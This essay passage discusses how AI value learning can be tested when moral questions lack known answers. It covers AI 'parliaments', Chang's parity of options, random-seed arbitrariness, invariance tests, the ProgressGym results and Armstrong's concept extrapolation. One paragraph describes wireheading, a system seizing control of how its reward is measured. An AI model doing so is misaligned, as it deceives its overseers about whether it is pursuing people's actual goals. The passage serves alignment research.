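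Experts respond to debunking arguments in conflicting ways, so there is no uncontroversial dataset for training an AI system to handle them or for testing whether it does. Dale and Saad therefore suggest a "parliament" of AI systems that differ in design, training data or instructions, and that can act only when a large share of them agree. Requiring agreement is meant to make rash action less likely, not to prove that an action is right. This assumes that temporary inaction is usually safer, which Dale and Saad admit is false in combat or on a motorway. Copies of one system that differ only in their random seed would make a weak parliament, because they share the same design, training data and instructions.

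Dale and Saad propose testing the parliament by asking three versions of GPT-4 whether to kill a human in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The test is useful because everyone knows the answer. A parliament that passed would show some resistance to bad arguments, but it might still have no sensible way to judge the simulation.

### Hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices have no best option, and that uncertainty isn't the reason. Someone deciding whether to become a physician or an architect may find each career better in some respects but neither better overall. The careers aren't equal either, because if they were, a slightly higher salary for architects should settle the matter, and often it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par".

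A reward model can't represent this. It gives each option a single number, so two options either score differently or tie exactly, and the smallest improvement to one breaks a tie. The McCusker Institute's *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, the abstract of a talk by Chang, makes the related complaint that current alignment methods assume a system must choose A, choose B or pick arbitrarily.

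Chang thinks picking arbitrarily is the wrong response to a hard choice. She allows a coin flip when the chooser is uncertain, when the options can't be compared, or when a vague concept leaves the matter open. But she holds that when options are on a par, nothing about how they relate makes a coin flip permissible. A random seed that determines the choice between two ways of living is in effect a coin flip that nobody knows about.

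In her view, people respond to hard choices by committing or drifting. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives her example of choosing a partner from Tom, Dick and Harry. Committing to Harry makes a life with him more valuable, while drifting into the relationship leaves him on a par with the other two. If commitments do create value, no amount of data collected before the choice can contain the answer.

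Many philosophers don't accept parity as a separate relation, and attribute hard choices to ignorance, vagueness or options that can't be compared. If they are right, Chang's rule allows a coin flip, and a choice would not be objectionable merely because it depended on the random seed.

### Whether arbitrariness matters when nothing is an error

This suggests a reply to the whole inference. If no fact makes the simulation better or worse than the research job, then neither Model A, which prefers the simulation, nor Model B, which prefers the job, is making an error. The lack of a test that could decide between them would therefore leave no error undetected.

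The reply is correct about error, but people would still have to live with the result. A government might build simulations if it relied on Model A and laboratories if it relied on Model B, and the difference would come from an arbitrarily chosen number.

How bad it is for a hidden coin flip to settle a choice depends on the choice. No fact determines which side of the road people should drive on, and a hidden coin flip would settle it well if everyone followed the result. But if two towns had equally good claims to a new hospital, residents of the losing town could reasonably object that a secret coin flip had decided it. They might have accepted a public lottery or a vote. Their complaint would be about how the decision was made, and it would hold even if there were no right answer.

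Accidents also shape what people value, as Grace acknowledges in the argument about reflection, so human values are already somewhat arbitrary without a random seed. However, different people's lives contain different accidents, which lead them to different values, and people can argue with each other and change their minds. With one widely used model, the same accident affects everyone at once. The objection is therefore strong when a single system makes large or irreversible decisions, and weak when several systems only give advice.

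Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* describes a "minimalist" aim for alignment: tying AI systems to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes. Under that aim, developers can accept different extrapolations from different seeds as long as all of them are plausible. They still have to decide which extrapolations count as plausible, and some people would exclude a society of simulations.

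The reply also depends on somebody knowing that there is no fact of the matter. Someone in 1776 could have said that "all men are created equal" had no settled meaning for women, and left the matter to chance. When it is unclear whether a question has an answer, a developer could have the system protect people's ability to decide later. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests a similar rule of maximising a person's agency when their preference is unclear, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. That rule is a value judgment too, but people on both sides of the disagreement about the simulation might accept it.

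### Tests that need only an invariance

Contrastive tests are the easiest substitute for a known answer. A developer could reword a dilemma or reorder the options and check whether the model's judgment changes. If it does, at least one of the two judgments is wrong by any standard that treats wording and order as irrelevant, even if nobody knows which.

Passing such a test shows much less. Suppose that a model's score for an option is v + b, where v is the value it has learned and b is the effect of the wording. The difference between two wordings is

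(v + b₁) − (v + b₂) = b₁ − b₂.

The learned value cancels out, so the test gives no information about it. Models A and B could both pass the test perfectly even if A rates the simulation 7 and B rates it 1.

People would fail some of these tests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people judge their own values. The test may still be valid, since most people would agree that order shouldn't matter. Other changes are more contentious. If a developer replaces a person in a dilemma with their digital copy, the expected result depends on whether digital minds matter as much as human ones, which is the kind of question the test was meant to avoid.

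People who disagree about a value can still agree on what it shouldn't depend on. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, imagines a model that scores a higher bank balance as better until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and as worse after that. The blockchain is a public record that keeps growing, so the model could fit all past data if that length hasn't been reached yet. Armstrong answers that people would reject such a reversal if asked, and that their views about how their values should behave can rule it out. A contrastive test could enforce this by changing the blockchain's length in a description and requiring the score to stay the same. Such tests could remove many bizarre models that fit the data equally well, but they can't choose between models that differ over something people care about, such as discovery versus the feeling of it.

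### Old texts and later moral views

Researchers could train a model only on old texts, such as those written by 1700, and have it extend the values in them to later questions. They could then compare its judgments with what people came to believe, which is known now but was not known in 1700.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a version of this test. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and, for each of nine centuries, trained two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. To summarise a model's values, the researchers asked it 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, averaged its answers over several ways of asking, and grouped the results into 19 dimensions.

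In the PG-Predict challenge, an AI system receives the preferences of one century after another. It scores higher the closer its values are to those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues compared systems that only learn each century's preferences with systems that also extrapolate the changes into the future.

Extrapolation did not clearly help. When training used a reward model, the best score was 29.5 with extrapolation and 23.3 without it. When training used the preferences directly, the best scores were 31.3 with extrapolation and 31.7 without it. The training method mattered at least as much as extrapolation, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that the reward model's starting point introduces its own biases. They call all these results exploratory.

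The models are also doubtful stand-ins for past people. Qiu and colleagues report that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Most of the historical texts are in English. Every model started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern writing, so even the thirteenth-century model's training included modern moral views. A clean test would require pretraining from scratch on old texts, which are much scarcer than modern ones.

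A better version could test the inference to human values quite directly. Researchers could pretrain several copies of a model on texts from before 1700, changing only the seed, and ask each copy about votes for women or the rights of factory workers. Comparing the copies' answers with each other and with later views would be the nearest thing to a labeled stress test for values.

If a model were tested on past changes in values, the labels would record what people later believed, and later beliefs are not always better. If a society's values got worse, the model that predicted the decline would score best. Moral realists could treat the later views only as evidence of what is right, and defenders of ideal reflection would have to ask how much of the change came from reflection and how much from wars, wealth or propaganda. Good performance on past changes would also be weak evidence that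 the model could judge a way of living with no historical parallel.

### Generating rival extrapolations

Armstrong's own proposal, concept extrapolation, starts by identifying different rules that fit the training data. In one of his examples, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then encounters pictures in which the face and the word conflict. The system should generate several candidate rules rather than settle on one, including a rule that classifies by the face and another that classifies by the word.

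Only some of the possible candidates are useful. In another example, a picture of one zero above another has the label "zero", and a picture of one above one has the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the pictures contain hundreds, because almost any part of either digit is enough to predict the label. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one show that the two digits can differ, so the system needs to consider the distinction between top and bottom. In the same way, a story about a simulation shows that someone can have the feeling of discovery without discovering anything, before anyone has judged which matters more. Such unlabelled examples could help with features that nobody has thought to mention, provided that some text or model of the world separates them.

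The next step might be to ask people which candidate they meant. Armstrong tells AXRP that this is only a practical stopgap for current systems and won't work in the end. He thinks one of the bigger challenges is getting the right extrapolation among the candidates, and that most of the problem is solved once a system is uncertain whether to aim for videos of happy people or for people who really are happy. A system that wireheads, meaning that it takes control of how its own reward is measured, would choose the videos. Armstrong gives 40% odds that a formula could identify wireheading well enough to exclude it without a value judgment.

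Another possibility is to compromise between the candidates by adding the logarithms of their scores, which Armstrong suggests as a placeholder for a better method. Suppose a society puts a share t of its scientists into simulations and the rest into laboratories. The candidate that counts only the feeling gives this a score of t, and the one that counts only discovery gives it 1 − t. The sum log t + log(1 − t) is highest at t = 1/2 and falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so maximizing it preserves some of both goods.

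The result depends on which candidates the system generates. If it generates three slightly different versions of the candidate that values feeling and one of the candidate that values discovery, the sum is roughly 3·log t + log(1 − t), which is highest at t = 3/4. Two training runs that generated different candidates could therefore recommend different societies, so the result would again depend on the seed. Armstrong also concedes that the method fails when candidates are directly opposed, such as one that values suffering and one that values its absence.

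Asking people has limits beyond those Armstrong mentions. Their answers may depend on the order in which they see the candidates, and a system that finds a thousand candidates can't ask a person about all of them. If the answer depends on reflection, a quick reply may differ from the one they would eventually give. But where the options really are on a par, there is no hidden answer for people to get wrong. Their reply would be a decision, and on Chang's view, committing to an option could give it a value it didn't have before.
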